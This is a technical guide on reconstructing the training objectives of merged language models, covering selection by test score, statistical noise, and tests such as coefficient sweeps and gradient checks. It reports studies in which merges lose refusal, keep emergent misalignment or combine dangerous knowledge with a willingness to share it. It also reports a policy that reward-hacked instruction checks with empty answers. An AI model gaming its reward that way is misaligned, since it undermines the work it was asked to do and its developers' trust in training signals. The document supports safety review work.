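Gemma 3 is the only release discussed so far whose documentation mentions averaged reward models, in its case an improved version of WARM. The reviewer can therefore enter "weight-averaged reward model" in the objective for Gemma 3's reinforcement learning stage. The reviewer should mark the number of parent models, their differences, their preference data and how WARM was improved as undisclosed. For Gemma 4, the whole entry is undisclosed.

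Other developers may average reward models without reporting it. An outsider usually has only the finished policy and can't tell from its weights whether the reward used to train it came from one network or an average of several. A reviewer inside the company should ask for the reward model that the reinforcement learning run loaded and any models that were averaged to make it, because developers have less reason to keep these files than the policy's checkpoints.

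## Accounting for merges chosen by test scores

Because a merge takes only minutes, developers can make many and keep the one with the best test result. That result, the selection score, then acts as an objective. If C is the set of candidate merges and S is the score, the released weights are

θ_merged = the θ in C with the highest S(θ)

This has the form of a training objective, except that the search covers a limited set of candidates instead of all possible weights.

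In the first section's example, the one-weight parents have losses θ² and (θ − 4)². Suppose the developers try shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the second parent, which give merged weights of 1, 2 and 3, and keep 3 because it does best on a coding test. This merged weight minimises 0.25θ² + 0.75(θ − 4)². The candidates lie between 0 and 4 because those values minimise the parents' losses, but the second loss has three times the weight of the first only because of the coding test.

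### What each kind of search maximises

A greedy soup uses accuracy on held-out data as its selection score, both to rank the fine-tuning runs, which it tries from best to worst, and to decide which ones to keep. For the 72-run experiment, Wortsman and colleagues measured accuracy on about 2% of ImageNet's training images, which they had set aside, and the method kept five runs. The greedy soup beat the plain average on ImageNet but not on the unfamiliar kinds of images, which played no part in the score. Its accuracy there was 50.75%, 0.7 points below the plain average's. The difference is small but in the direction one would expect if the score acts as an objective.

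In a grid search, developers try a fixed list of coefficients and keep the merge with the best average result on held-out data. Trying eleven values for each of eight task vectors would require 11⁸, or about 214 million, merges, so developers often use one coefficient for all the task vectors. The score then determines how far the model moves from its starting point, but not the relative weight of each parent.

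Evolutionary merging can search more settings at once. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used it in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* to build a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese. They merged a Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all descended from Mistral 7B, using DARE and TIES together. Each parent had two settings, a coefficient and the share of its changes to keep, which made six in total. A search algorithm called CMA-ES drew a small batch of random settings, scored the resulting merges, and drew the next batch closer to the best ones. After 1,000 merges, the team kept the one with the highest score on 1,069 translated GSM8K problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

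This merge solved 52.0% of 250 other problems, compared with 30.0% for the best parent. A DARE and TIES merge of the same parents with settings from a popular guide solved 35.2%. Both merges come from the same training losses, so the search accounts for most of the improvement over the best parent.

Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each parent on the 1,069 problems, and the best of these models scored 43.2%. A reviewer of that model would list the problems in its composite objective. The merge gained more from the same problems, so it would be hard to justify leaving them out of its objective just because no gradient step used them.

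### Merges with a stated criterion

Some methods calculate the merge by minimising a written formula, which the reviewer can copy. RegMean, which Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, tries to make each linear layer of the merged model produce the same outputs as the parents' layers. For two parents, it finds the weights W that minimise

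‖X₁W − X₁W₁‖² + ‖X₂W − X₂W₂‖²

where Wᵢ is parent i's version of the layer and Xᵢ holds the inputs that the layer received on that parent's training data. The solution is

W = (X₁ᵀX₁ + X₂ᵀX₂)⁻¹ (X₁ᵀX₁W₁ + X₂ᵀX₂W₂)

For a layer with a single weight, this is an average in which each parent counts in proportion to the sum of its squared inputs. If the parents' weights are 2 and 4 and those sums are 3 and 1, the merged weight is (3 × 2 + 1 × 4)/4 = 2.5.

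This criterion rewards similarity to the parents, whatever they learned. If a parent flatters its users, the criterion favors preserving the flattery on that parent's data. RegMean also doesn't guarantee a low training loss. When Jin and colleagues merged five RoBERTa-base emotion classifiers, RegMean scored 38.7, compared with 21.3 for a plain average and 47.8 for a jointly trained model.

The formula also leaves out parts of the method. RegMean takes plain averages of embeddings and bias terms. It matches each layer on inputs from the parents, although the merged model's earlier layers will produce slightly different ones. It also multiplies the off-diagonal entries of each XᵢᵀXᵢ by a factor, usually 0.9, because some merged models otherwise break down. This scaling amounts to penalising distance from the parents' weights. One variant adds parents one at a time according to their validation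 scores, as in a greedy soup. The record of such a merge should include both the formula and the selection score.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaMerging*, choose merge coefficients by lowering the entropy of the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test examples. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible answers. It's 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.33 for a 90–10 one, whether or not the favoured answer is right. The method lowers H by gradient descent, so a reviewer should record it as a short training stage in which only the coefficients change.

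Yang and colleagues justify using entropy in place of the loss by reporting a correlation of 0.87 between the two across test examples. This shows that confident predictions tend to be right, but not that making a model more confident will make it more accurate. In their main test, lowering entropy usually did improve accuracy. The average on eight image tasks rose from 69.1% with ordinary task arithmetic to 80.1% with a separate coefficient for each layer of each parent. But on images with one kind of added noise, accuracy on satellite scenes fell from 49.1% to 30.8%, even though the average over four tasks rose. The composite objective should therefore list "low prediction entropy" rather than "high accuracy".

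### How a coefficient search limits the influence of the score

A coefficient search can reach only some settings of a model's weights. Suppose a model has three weights and its two task vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). No choice of coefficients changes the third weight, even if changing it would raise the selection score. In general, each candidate differs from the base model by a weighted sum of the task vectors. The set of all such sums, called the span, has at most nine dimensions when there are nine task vectors, while the model may have billions of weights.

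Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind AdaMerging, call this restriction an implicit regularisation in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*. Regularisation is anything that stops a model from fitting its data too closely, usually a penalty in the loss. The restriction has the same effect as an infinite penalty on leaving the span, although the loss has no explicit term for it.

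To test whether the restriction helps, they compared searching for merge coefficients with fine-tuning the merged model by gradient descent, which can leave the span. Both methods used the same held-out data, and the comparison covered nine image tasks and four language tasks. The table shows average test scores for task arithmetic. The third column gives the best test result from several search methods, which favours the span in this comparison.

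| Model | Search over one shared coefficient | Best found in the span | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 (images) | 62.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| ViT-L-14 (images) | 76.7 | 79.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 70.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.0 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.2 | 77.2 | 80.8 |

The paper reports that gradient descent consistently beat the best result in the span, but its figures show a narrow exception for Qwen3-0.6B. The gains were much larger for the image models than for the language models.

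For ViT-B-32, the whole gradient-descent update raised accuracy by 17.7 points, while the part inside the span, applied alone, left it almost unchanged (−0.04 points). The part outside the span was also about 11 times as long as the part inside it, but that means little by itself, because almost any change to millions of weights lies mostly outside a nine-dimensional span.

The restriction did help when data was scarce. With only two image tasks and very few examples per class, gradient descent fitted the examples perfectly but did worse on the test than a coefficient search. Gradient descent also lost its advantage when Yang and colleagues cut the nine-task data to the same size, so the amount of data seems to matter more than the number of tasks.

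A coefficient search therefore usually gives the selection score less influence than training on the same data would. The composite objective should list the score together with the restriction on the search, for example "highest average accuracy among weighted sums of these nine task vectors". Akiba and colleagues' search had somewhat more freedom because it also chose what share of each parent's changes to keep, which alters the task vectors themselves.

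Even with the restriction, a merge can still lose abilities that the score doesn't measure. For Qwen3-1.7B, the coefficient search over the four language tasks produced a merge that solved only 21.7% of the problems in MBPP, a programming test. Gradient descent from the same merge raised this to 50.0%, close to the pre-trained model's 50.7%, although neither method used programming data.

A coefficient search also leaves no trace in the weights. Every candidate is an exact weighted sum of the parents, so the least-squares check from the second section will confirm the winning coefficients but won't show how many merges the developers tried.

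### How noise affects the choice

*VibeTraining-Bench* tests how well AI agents can improve a smaller model in a limited time. In the merging log described earlier, the merge at 0.25 and 0.75 solved 12 of 50 validation tasks, and the one at 0.30 and 0.70 solved 5. Each model attempted each task once, with random sampling, so a second run could have given different scores.

If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

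√(0.24 × 0.76/50 + 0.10 × 0.90/50) = 0.074

or about 7 percentage points. The observed difference of 14 points is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about two. It's weaker evidence than that suggests, because these were the highest and lowest scores in the log. Both parents solved 10 tasks, and so did the average of three checkpoints. If all five models had the same true success rate, 47 out of 250, the best of them would solve 12 or 13 tasks on average and the worst about 6. The scores therefore give no good reason to think that the chosen merge was better than its parents.

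The independence assumption matters because every model attempted the same 50 tasks. The standard error falls to 4.9 points if the better merge solved all five tasks that the other solved, and rises to 8.0 if they solved no tasks in common. A reviewer would need the results for each task to know which figure is closer. The agent also submitted the chosen merge for scoring six more times, with one failure, and those repeat scores would show directly how much luck was involved.

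Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The next table shows the expected size of this bias when all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent.

| Candidates | 50 tasks, true rate 20% | 1,069 problems, true rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 14.2 points | 3.8 points |
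| 1,000 | 18.3 points | 5.0 points |

The last column matches the size of Akiba and colleagues' selection test. The bias in their selection scores was probably below 5 points, because merges with similar settings make similar mistakes. Their 52.0% was measured on separate problems, so this bias doesn't affect it.

Usually some candidates really are better than others, and then part of the winner's lead is real. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise has one of 5.7, as with 50 tasks, the real part is about

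3²/(3² + 5.7²) = 22%

So a winner that scores 10 points above the average candidate is probably only about 2 points better. A noisier score makes the choice more random, so the score explains less about the merged model. The composite objective should therefore include the number of candidates and the size of the test along with the score.

Results on the benchmark's hidden tests are another reason for caution. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another model, Kimi-K3, each submitted a system for terminal tasks that had solved 12 of the 50 validation tasks, but the two systems scored 13.5% and 22.4%, respectively, on the hidden test.

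### What to request from the developers

The reviewer should ask for every candidate the developers tried, including the discarded ones, with its coefficients, its score on each test and, where possible, its result on each question. The reviewer also needs the formula that combined the scores. Asking is worthwhile even when the released model is a single checkpoint, because it may have been chosen over merges, as Soofi S was over 22.

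The reviewer should then ask whether the scores included any test of safety or honesty and, if so, whether that test counted towards the total or only set a minimum. In the Qwen experiments from the first section, two ways of merging the same experts gave refusal rates of 17% and 68.5%. Developers who chose between those merges by mathematics score would also be setting the refusal rate, perhaps without knowing it. If they didn't know, the refusal rate wouldn't be evidence of how much they wanted the model to refuse.

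Finally, the reviewer should ask for results on tests that played no part in choosing the merge, and check that those tests were in fact kept separate. AdaMerging, for example, tunes its coefficients on the test inputs, though without their labels. When Akiba and colleagues built models by stacking layers from different parents, they tried every order of the parents and reported the best scores, so those scores may be slightly too high even though the main search used separate problems.

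A selection test can also be unreliable if the parent models trained on its problems. Akiba and colleagues first considered choosing merges by their scores on GSM8K's training problems, but found that these scores didn't measure ability accurately because the mathematics models had already trained on those problems. A search using such problems might favour whichever parent had memorised the most answers.

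### Whether the same applies to every trained model

One could object that developers use validation scores to choose every model, not only merges. They use them to set learning rates, decide when to stop training and pick the best of several runs, which Wortsman and colleagues call the conventional recipe. Reviewers don't usually count those scores as part of the objective, so it may seem unfair to count them for merges.

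The objection is a good reason to record selection scores for ordinary training as well. But leaving them out matters more for merges, partly because candidates are so easy to produce. Wortsman and colleagues needed 72 fine-tuning runs to get 72 candidates, while Akiba and colleagues got 1,000 from three existing models.

The larger difference is that, when the parents learned different things, choosing the coefficients also chooses how much each parent's loss counts. Runs that differ only in learning rate or length all lower the same loss, so picking the best one finds a better solution to the same problem. Developers who pick a data mixture by test score also choose how much each loss counts, but the training record then shows the mixture's proportions. With a merge, the reviewer has to work out the proportions from the coefficients and the curvature, and sometimes no set of proportions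 matches the merge.

The objection is mostly right for an average of late checkpoints from one run, with the same data and loss throughout. In that case, choosing the averaging window by test score is much like choosing when to stop training, and a note in the record of the merge is enough.

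## Testing whether the reconstructed objective explains the merged model

The reviewer now has a candidate objective for the merge, consisting of a list of losses and rewards, usually with weights, and sometimes a selection score. This candidate depends on assumptions about curvature and how far each parent trained, so the reviewer should test it on the merged model. The four tests, from least to most effort, are comparing the merge with its parents, sweeping the merge coefficients, measuring gradients at the merged weights, and training a small model on the candidate objective.

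Researchers already use parent comparisons, coefficient sweeps and joint training to study merging, and the gradient calculation comes from published work on training with several losses. Using these methods to accept or reject a reconstructed objective is a new proposal, as are the rules below for interpreting the results, so there are no established thresholds for passing.

### Comparing the merge with its parents

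The reviewer computes each loss in the candidate objective for the merged model and every parent, using the parents' training data. The reviewer then tests the same models on the behaviours that matter to the review, such as refusal or flattery. Any result for the merged model that falls outside the parents' range needs an explanation.

If a loss is bowl-shaped and the merge coefficients are positive and sum to one, the merged model's loss can't exceed the worst parent's. If it does, there is a barrier between the parents, and the formulas that turn λ into μ don't apply. A loss below every parent's means that no parent had reached the minimum, which is normal for checkpoints from one run. If one parent beats the merged model on every loss, the merged model is Pareto-dominated and the reviewer doesn't need to test further.

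Behaviour follows no such rule. If one parent knows how to make a dangerous substance but refuses to explain it, and the other would explain it but lacks the knowledge, the merged model could have both the knowledge and the willingness. That would be a serious finding, but it wouldn't refute the candidate objective, because a model trained jointly on the same losses might also have both.

It can be hard to establish that a merge beats all its parents. In a study of publicly shared models, Hitit and colleagues report that task arithmetic with four or more checkpoints usually beat the best single checkpoint for three of the four base models. For Qwen3-4B, the merge of all twelve checkpoints beat it by an average of 1.72 points across 16 benchmarks. But the table that gives this result also shows 75% of the individual Qwen3-4B checkpoints beating the "best" one, which is impossible. The other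 three models have the same problem to a lesser degree. The comparison with the base models is more reliable. The twelve-checkpoint merges beat them by 0.7 to 1.6 points, although only a quarter of the individual checkpoints did.

Each of the four pools also included at least one "abliterated" model, modified to remove its tendency to refuse. The pool for Llama 3.2 3B contained a safety-tuned model as well. None of the 16 benchmarks tests refusal, so the study doesn't show which of these parents influenced the merge more.

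A result can also contradict the candidate objective even when it falls within the parents' range. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and another to refuse adversarial requests. They then merged the two with equal coefficients. The table gives percentages.

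| Model | Correct harm grades | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Harm-grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept most of the refusal behavior but lost most of the grading ability. Random guessing would get about 25% of the grades right, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade. The few results outside the parents' range miss it by very little, such as 72.9 against 73.8 for harmless prompts. With 500 prompts, a rate near 73% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of 0.9 would mean little. The larger problem is that "half grading, half refusal" would badly misdescribe the linear merge, which behaves much more like the refusal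 parent.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the refusal parent's task vector, which was four to five times as long as the other parent's in every layer. The refusal parent had trained on 262,000 examples and the other on about 9,000, which fits the earlier rule that, for the same λ, a parent that trained for more steps has more influence. However, when they cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, the linear merge still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation.

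Tests should cover what each parent learned directly and any wider side effects. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They merged adapters, which are small sets of added weights, rather than whole models. One adapter had learned bad medical advice and the other risky financial advice. An equal merge kept 95% of the broad misalignment expected from the parents' average on Qwen2.5-14B and 92% on Llama-3.1-8B. When one parent was harmless, an equal merge kept 1% and 0%, respectively.

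Removing the broad misalignment took a smaller share of the harmless partner than removing the narrow kind. At a share of 0.4 on Qwen2.5-14B, the merge kept 10% of the medical parent's broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A reviewer who asked only general questions might therefore approve a merge that still gave dangerous medical advice. But merging can also remove both problems, and a 10% share was enough when Zhou and Rodolà used a strongly aligned partner without rescaling its weights. Song and Zheng also cite methods that use merging to restore safety lost in fine-tuning.

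To establish that a merge is safe, the reviewer should score whole answers, not just count refusals, and include harmless prompts. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes simple merges that began with a refusal but then gave part of the harmful content, and others that refused harmless questions about basic medical triage. Song and Zheng also recommend adversarial testing and checking whether safety holds at different levels of capability.

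### Sweeping the coefficients

In a sweep, the reviewer merges the same parents again with different coefficients and measures each resulting model. For two parents, steps of 0.1 are a reasonable start, with finer steps around the developer's λ. If the candidate objective is a weighted sum of smooth losses, a small change in λ should usually change the model's behaviour only a little. If behaviour jumps near the developer's value, the objective weights are a poor guide to that behaviour, even if the losses change smoothly.

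Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of several models at a range of weights, mainly using SLERP. The table shows some of their results for Gemma-3-12B. ToxiGen is a hate-speech test on which higher scores are safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer. IFEval measures instruction following, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured here on MMLU-Pro.

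| λ | ToxiGen | WMDP | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 42.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 42.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 0.43 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 39.8 | 0.53 |

Moving a tenth of the way back to the pre-trained model lost 28 of the 43 points that instruction tuning had added on ToxiGen, but only about one point on IFEval. Qwen2.5-7B had a similar drop, from 82.8 to 58.1. We would not expect such a large drop if λ = 0.9 only raised the KL penalty from β to β/0.9, an 11% increase.

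The Gemma score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5, which looks more like a model giving the same answer to every item than a gradual change in toxicity. A reviewer who sees this pattern should read the outputs before drawing conclusions about safety.

Hu and colleagues conclude that no merge is less safe than the pre-trained model, but their figures don't quite support this. Some Qwen merges scored up to 2.5 points lower on ToxiGen, and in both families WMDP scores rose above those of both parents. The first test would flag the WMDP result. Gemma's merges probably scored higher on WMDP because they answer knowledge questions better in general, since their MMLU-Pro accuracy also rose above that of both parents.

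Merging also reduced overconfidence, the study's closest proxy for honesty. At λ = 0.5, the merged Gemma model had half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned model. Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a simple default, but that merge did no better than the pre-trained model on their safety test and scored 30 points below the instruction-tuned model on IFEval.

Earlier experiments suggest why refusal might change abruptly. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports moving the weights of Llama 2 7B chat in random directions. The model refused harmful requests within a region the paper calls a safety basin, but outside it the model stopped refusing, though it could still write fluently. The region was wider for the 13-billion-parameter model. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the idea of a safety basin. A merge could move a model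 out of such a region with little change in its language-modelling loss, so the sweep has to measure refusal directly.

A flat sweep can also be misleading. Hitit and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed as they raised task arithmetic's λ from 0.1 to 1.9. Their mergekit settings divided the summed task vectors by the number of models. The average of twelve perpendicular task vectors of equal length is only 0.29 times as long as each vector, so the merges stayed close to the base model. Without the division, the same λ moved the weights twelve times as far, and accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. The record of the merge should therefore include the normalisation setting.

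With many parents, a full sweep is impractical. Eight coefficients that sum to one, in steps of 0.1, have 19,448 combinations. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, instead measure each parent and each equal merge of two parents, a total of 36 models for eight parents. They estimate the score of any other merge as

Σ λᵢ(2λᵢ − 1)Mᵢ + Σ 4λᵢλⱼMᵢⱼ

where Mᵢ is parent i's score, Mᵢⱼ is the score of the equal merge of i and j, and the second sum counts each pair once. If two parents score 80 and 20 and their equal merge scores 30, the estimate for coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25 is 30 − 2.5 + 22.5 = 50.

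Jeong and colleagues tested these estimates on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 150 merges of eight parents for each, including a safety expert. They estimated each merge's average over five domains, with HarmBench as the safety test. The rank correlation between estimated and measured averages was 0.94 for Gemma and 0.96 for Llama. Measuring the 36 models on one H100 processor took about five hours for Gemma and about four for Llama. The MAP method of Li and colleagues would need at least 45 measurements.

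These estimates are much less reliable for individual abilities. For Gemma's mathematics score, the rank correlation was −0.24. A quadratic curve also can't represent a sudden loss of refusal. A reviewer can use SLIM to find promising merges, including ones that might dominate the developer's, but then has to build and measure them.

### The gradient test

The third test checks whether any objective weights could make the merged model a minimum. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest. At the minimum of a weighted sum of losses, their weighted gradients cancel. The reviewer computes the gradient gᵢ of each loss at the merged weights, and then finds the μ's that minimise

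‖μ₁g₁ + μ₂g₂ + … + μₖgₖ‖

where no μ is negative and they sum to one. Rewards enter with their sign reversed.

This calculation comes from multiple-gradient descent, a method for lowering several losses at once. Désidéri (2012) introduced it in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, and Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted it to large neural networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*. If the smallest sum isn't zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers every loss. The algorithm takes that step and repeats the calculation throughout training, but a reviewer needs to do the calculation only once, at the merged weights. If the smallest sum is zero, the algorithm stops, and the model is called Pareto-stationary. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) describes the same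 stopping condition.

For two losses, Sener and Koltun give the solution directly:

μ₁ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

If the result is below 0, the reviewer uses 0, and if it is above 1, the reviewer uses 1. In the earlier one-weight example, the losses θ² and 9(θ − 1)² have gradients of 1 and −9 at the merged weight, 0.5. The formula gives μ₁ = 90/100 = 0.9, so μ₂ is 0.1 and the weighted sum of the gradients is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. These objective weights are the same as before, but this calculation doesn't use the merge coefficients.

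In the two-weight example, the gradients at the midpoint are (1, 9) and (−9, −1). Among the permitted weights, 0.5 and 0.5 give the shortest weighted sum, (−4, 4), which has length about 5.7. Because this sum is not zero, the merge has no implied objective. The merge can be improved by subtracting a tenth of the sum from the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which gives (0.9, 0.1), the point that dominated the merge in the earlier section.

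With more losses, Sener and Koltun find the weights with a short iterative search that uses only the dot products between gradients. Five losses require 15 dot products, counting each gradient's product with itself. Most of the computation goes into calculating one gradient per loss over enough data.

Real networks rarely reach a sum of zero, even after ordinary joint training, because training stops before the exact minimum. The reviewer therefore needs a baseline model trained jointly on the same losses. For each model, the reviewer can divide the length of the smallest sum by the weighted average of the separate gradients' lengths. This ratio is 0 and 0.62 in the two examples. If it is 0.35 for the merged model and 0.30 for the jointly trained one, the merged model's gradients cancel nearly as completely. The reviewer should also report the undivided lengths, because all the gradients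 can be tiny near a minimum, and the ratio may then mostly reflect noise.

That noise can be large. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) points out that exact gradients are often unavailable or take too much computation, so the reviewer would estimate them from a sample. Suppose the true weighted sum has a squared length of 1 and sampling adds errors with an average squared length of 4. The estimated sum then has an average squared length of 5. One solution is to split the data into three parts, choose the μ's on the first, compute the weighted sum separately on the other two, and take the dot product of those sums. If their errors are unrelated, this product averages 1, the true squared length.

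The sum can also be small because of only one loss. If the merged model is near the minimum of an easy loss, putting all the weight on that loss makes the sum almost zero, regardless of the other losses. The reviewer should therefore report the μ's from the test, then repeat the calculation with the μ's in the candidate objective. If only the first sum is small, the test supports an objective other than the candidate.

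Even an exact zero doesn't prove that the merge is optimal. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) explains that, when losses aren't bowl-shaped, a model can be Pareto-stationary although better ones exist. The averaged network from the first section, whose weights are all 0, is an extreme case. Changing any one weight leaves the output at 0, so the gradient of every loss is zero. The network passes the gradient test for any choice of μ's, but fails the first test because both parents do better. A near-zero sum is therefore evidence for an implied objective only if the merge has also passed the first test.

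### Training a small model on the candidate objective

The most direct test is to train a model on the candidate objective and compare it with the merged model. This is often too expensive at full size, so the reviewer reproduces the pipeline on a smaller model from the same family. The reviewer trains the parents on their original losses, merges them with the developer's recipe, and trains another copy on the weighted sum of those losses. The μ's should be estimated again at the smaller size, since curvature and the distance between parents may differ there.

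Published experiments make the comparison plausible for parent models that were trained only briefly. *Merge to Mix* (2025) reports a strong linear correlation between the accuracy of merged models and that of models fine-tuned on the corresponding data mixtures. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) uses merges in place of mixture-trained models during pre-training, provided the weight changes are small.

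In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared merging models with mixing their training data. They trained a mathematics expert and a code expert on 25 billion tokens each, then merged them in nine proportions. They also trained nine models for 25 billion tokens each on data mixed in the same proportions. The proportions ranked in nearly the same order under both methods, with a rank correlation above 0.9, but the two sets of scores differed by a consistent offset.

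The offset doesn't matter for their purpose, which is to choose a data mixture with little compute, but it does matter for a reviewer. If the jointly trained model had a slightly lower value on every loss, it would dominate the merge, even if the two methods ranked every proportion identically.

Wang and colleagues also derive approximate formulas for the two kinds of model when each merge coefficient equals the share of data. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

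θ_merged − θ_joint ≈ ½(ηT)² × [μ₁H₁(g₁ − ḡ) + … + μₖHₖ(gₖ − ḡ)]

where η is the learning rate, T the number of steps, and Hᵢ and gᵢ the curvature and gradient of loss i at the starting model. The weighted average of the gradients is ḡ. The gap is zero to this order if all the losses have the same curvature, which is also the condition that Zangooei and colleagues found for quadratic losses. Otherwise it grows with the square of the training length, as it did for summed task vectors, so the small parents should train until they have moved about as far, relative to their size, as the real ones did.

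On new data, the merge also benefits because its parents' errors partly cancel, as Zangooei and colleagues describe. If both parents have the same error variance and their errors have correlation ρ, an equal average has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance. A fairer comparison on new data would therefore use the average of two jointly trained runs with different random seeds. The spread between runs also shows how large a difference chance could produce.

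The comparison should include behaviours that no loss measured directly. Zhou and Rodolà tested merges of activation oracles, which are adapters trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. One parent had learned to classify activity and the other to answer questions about hidden instructions. A third oracle had trained on both tasks. They then tested all the oracles on a task none had trained for, extracting a secret word that the model being examined had learned to conceal. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, the parents at most 9.5%, and the merges 6.2% to 12.6%.

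The best merge was about half as successful as the joint oracle at finding secret words, but kept 84% of the oracle's above-chance classification ability. Scores on the trained task alone would have made the two models look much more alike than they were. Zhou and Rodolà also calculated that no weighted sum of the two parents' changes could reproduce more than 37% of the squared length of the joint oracle's change on Qwen3-8B. Adding back the missing part gradually restored the ability. In a case like this, the joint objective doesn't explain the merge's behaviour, and adjusting the coefficients wouldn't fix that.

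Results from a small model may not hold at full size. Hu and colleagues found that merging barely improved accuracy for small Gemma 3 models but raised it by more than four points for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. Ai2's mid-training merges for Olmo 3 helped only at the larger size. If the budget allows, the reviewer should run the comparison at two sizes. If the gap between the merge and the joint model shrinks with size, it is weak evidence against the candidate objective. If the gap stays the same or grows, that is a good reason to reject the objective.

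## Writing up a pipeline that trains, merges and trains again

The Russian company T-Tech runs the language model T-pro 2.1 on its own servers, where it handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications. It is a good worked example because *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward for every reinforcement learning run and compares the final merge with joint training.

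T-Tech started from Qwen3-32B, adapted its tokenizer to Russian, and fine-tuned it once on examples of every kind of task the company cared about. It then trained three copies of this model separately with GRPO: a general expert for dialogue, an expert in following instructions, and an expert in function calling (choosing a software tool and filling in its arguments). It combined the three experts with two SLERP merges. T-Tech also tried a short round of supervised training on the merged model but left it out of the final pipeline.

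### The three stated rewards

The general expert's reward is based on a reward model's score, R. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, so T-Tech multiplied R by 1 − α, where α depends on how the answer's length compares with that of a larger Qwen model's answer to the same prompt. According to the paper's description, the penalty begins at a deviation of 10% and reaches full size at 30%. At 20%, a score of 2 becomes 1 and a score of −2 becomes −3. But the printed formula uses the ratio of the two lengths instead of the ratio minus one, which would remove the whole reward from any good answer more than 30% as long as the larger model's. This is probably a slip, because training barely shortened the answers (from 1,332 tokens to 1,261 on one test). A reviewer should still check the code, because the two versions are very different objectives.

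The instruction-following expert's reward, V, comes from programs that check whether an answer meets the prompt's constraints. When trained on V alone, the policy learned to write empty answers that passed the checks. Given a statistics question and told to make the first letters of the lines spell "EXAMPLE", it wrote only those seven letters. T-Tech therefore also compared each answer's reward-model score with the average score of eight answers from the larger Qwen model. An answer that passes the checks gets V + 1 if it beats that average and V − 0.5 if it doesn't.

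The function-calling expert gets a reward of 1 for a call that exactly matches the reference, or for making no call where the reference has none, and 0 otherwise. The policy trained with this reward called tools too readily. T-Tech corrected this by removing the right tool from some examples and making a refusal the target. In a test at full size, adding these examples raised the detection of requests that no tool fits from 78.3% to 88.5%. A composite objective that gave only the reward formula would omit this correction, so the entry needs to include the data mixture too.

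### Why T-Tech didn't train jointly

Tsymboi and colleagues first tried joint training on an eight-billion-parameter model. Training on the two checkable rewards together raised instruction following from 73.1% to 80.1% but lowered English function calling from 61.2% to 54.5%. Adding the general reward restored function calling but lowered instruction following to 68.7%, below where it had started. They then ran the best joint recipes at full size. The table compares these with the experts and with several ways of merging them, using Russian tests except where noted.

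| Model | Public dialogue test | In-house dialogue test | Instruction following | Function calling, English | Function calling, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 92.5 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 68.6 | 58.2 |
| General expert | 95.3 | 70.7 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 55.6 |
| Instruction expert | 94.9 | 64.3 | 82.7 | 68.2 | 59.8 |
| Function-calling expert | 92.1 | 62.7 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 66.7 |
| Two SLERP merges (deployed) | 93.9 | 69.6 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 66.0 |
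| The same, with polish | 94.1 | 68.1 | 79.5 | 71.8 | 65.4 |
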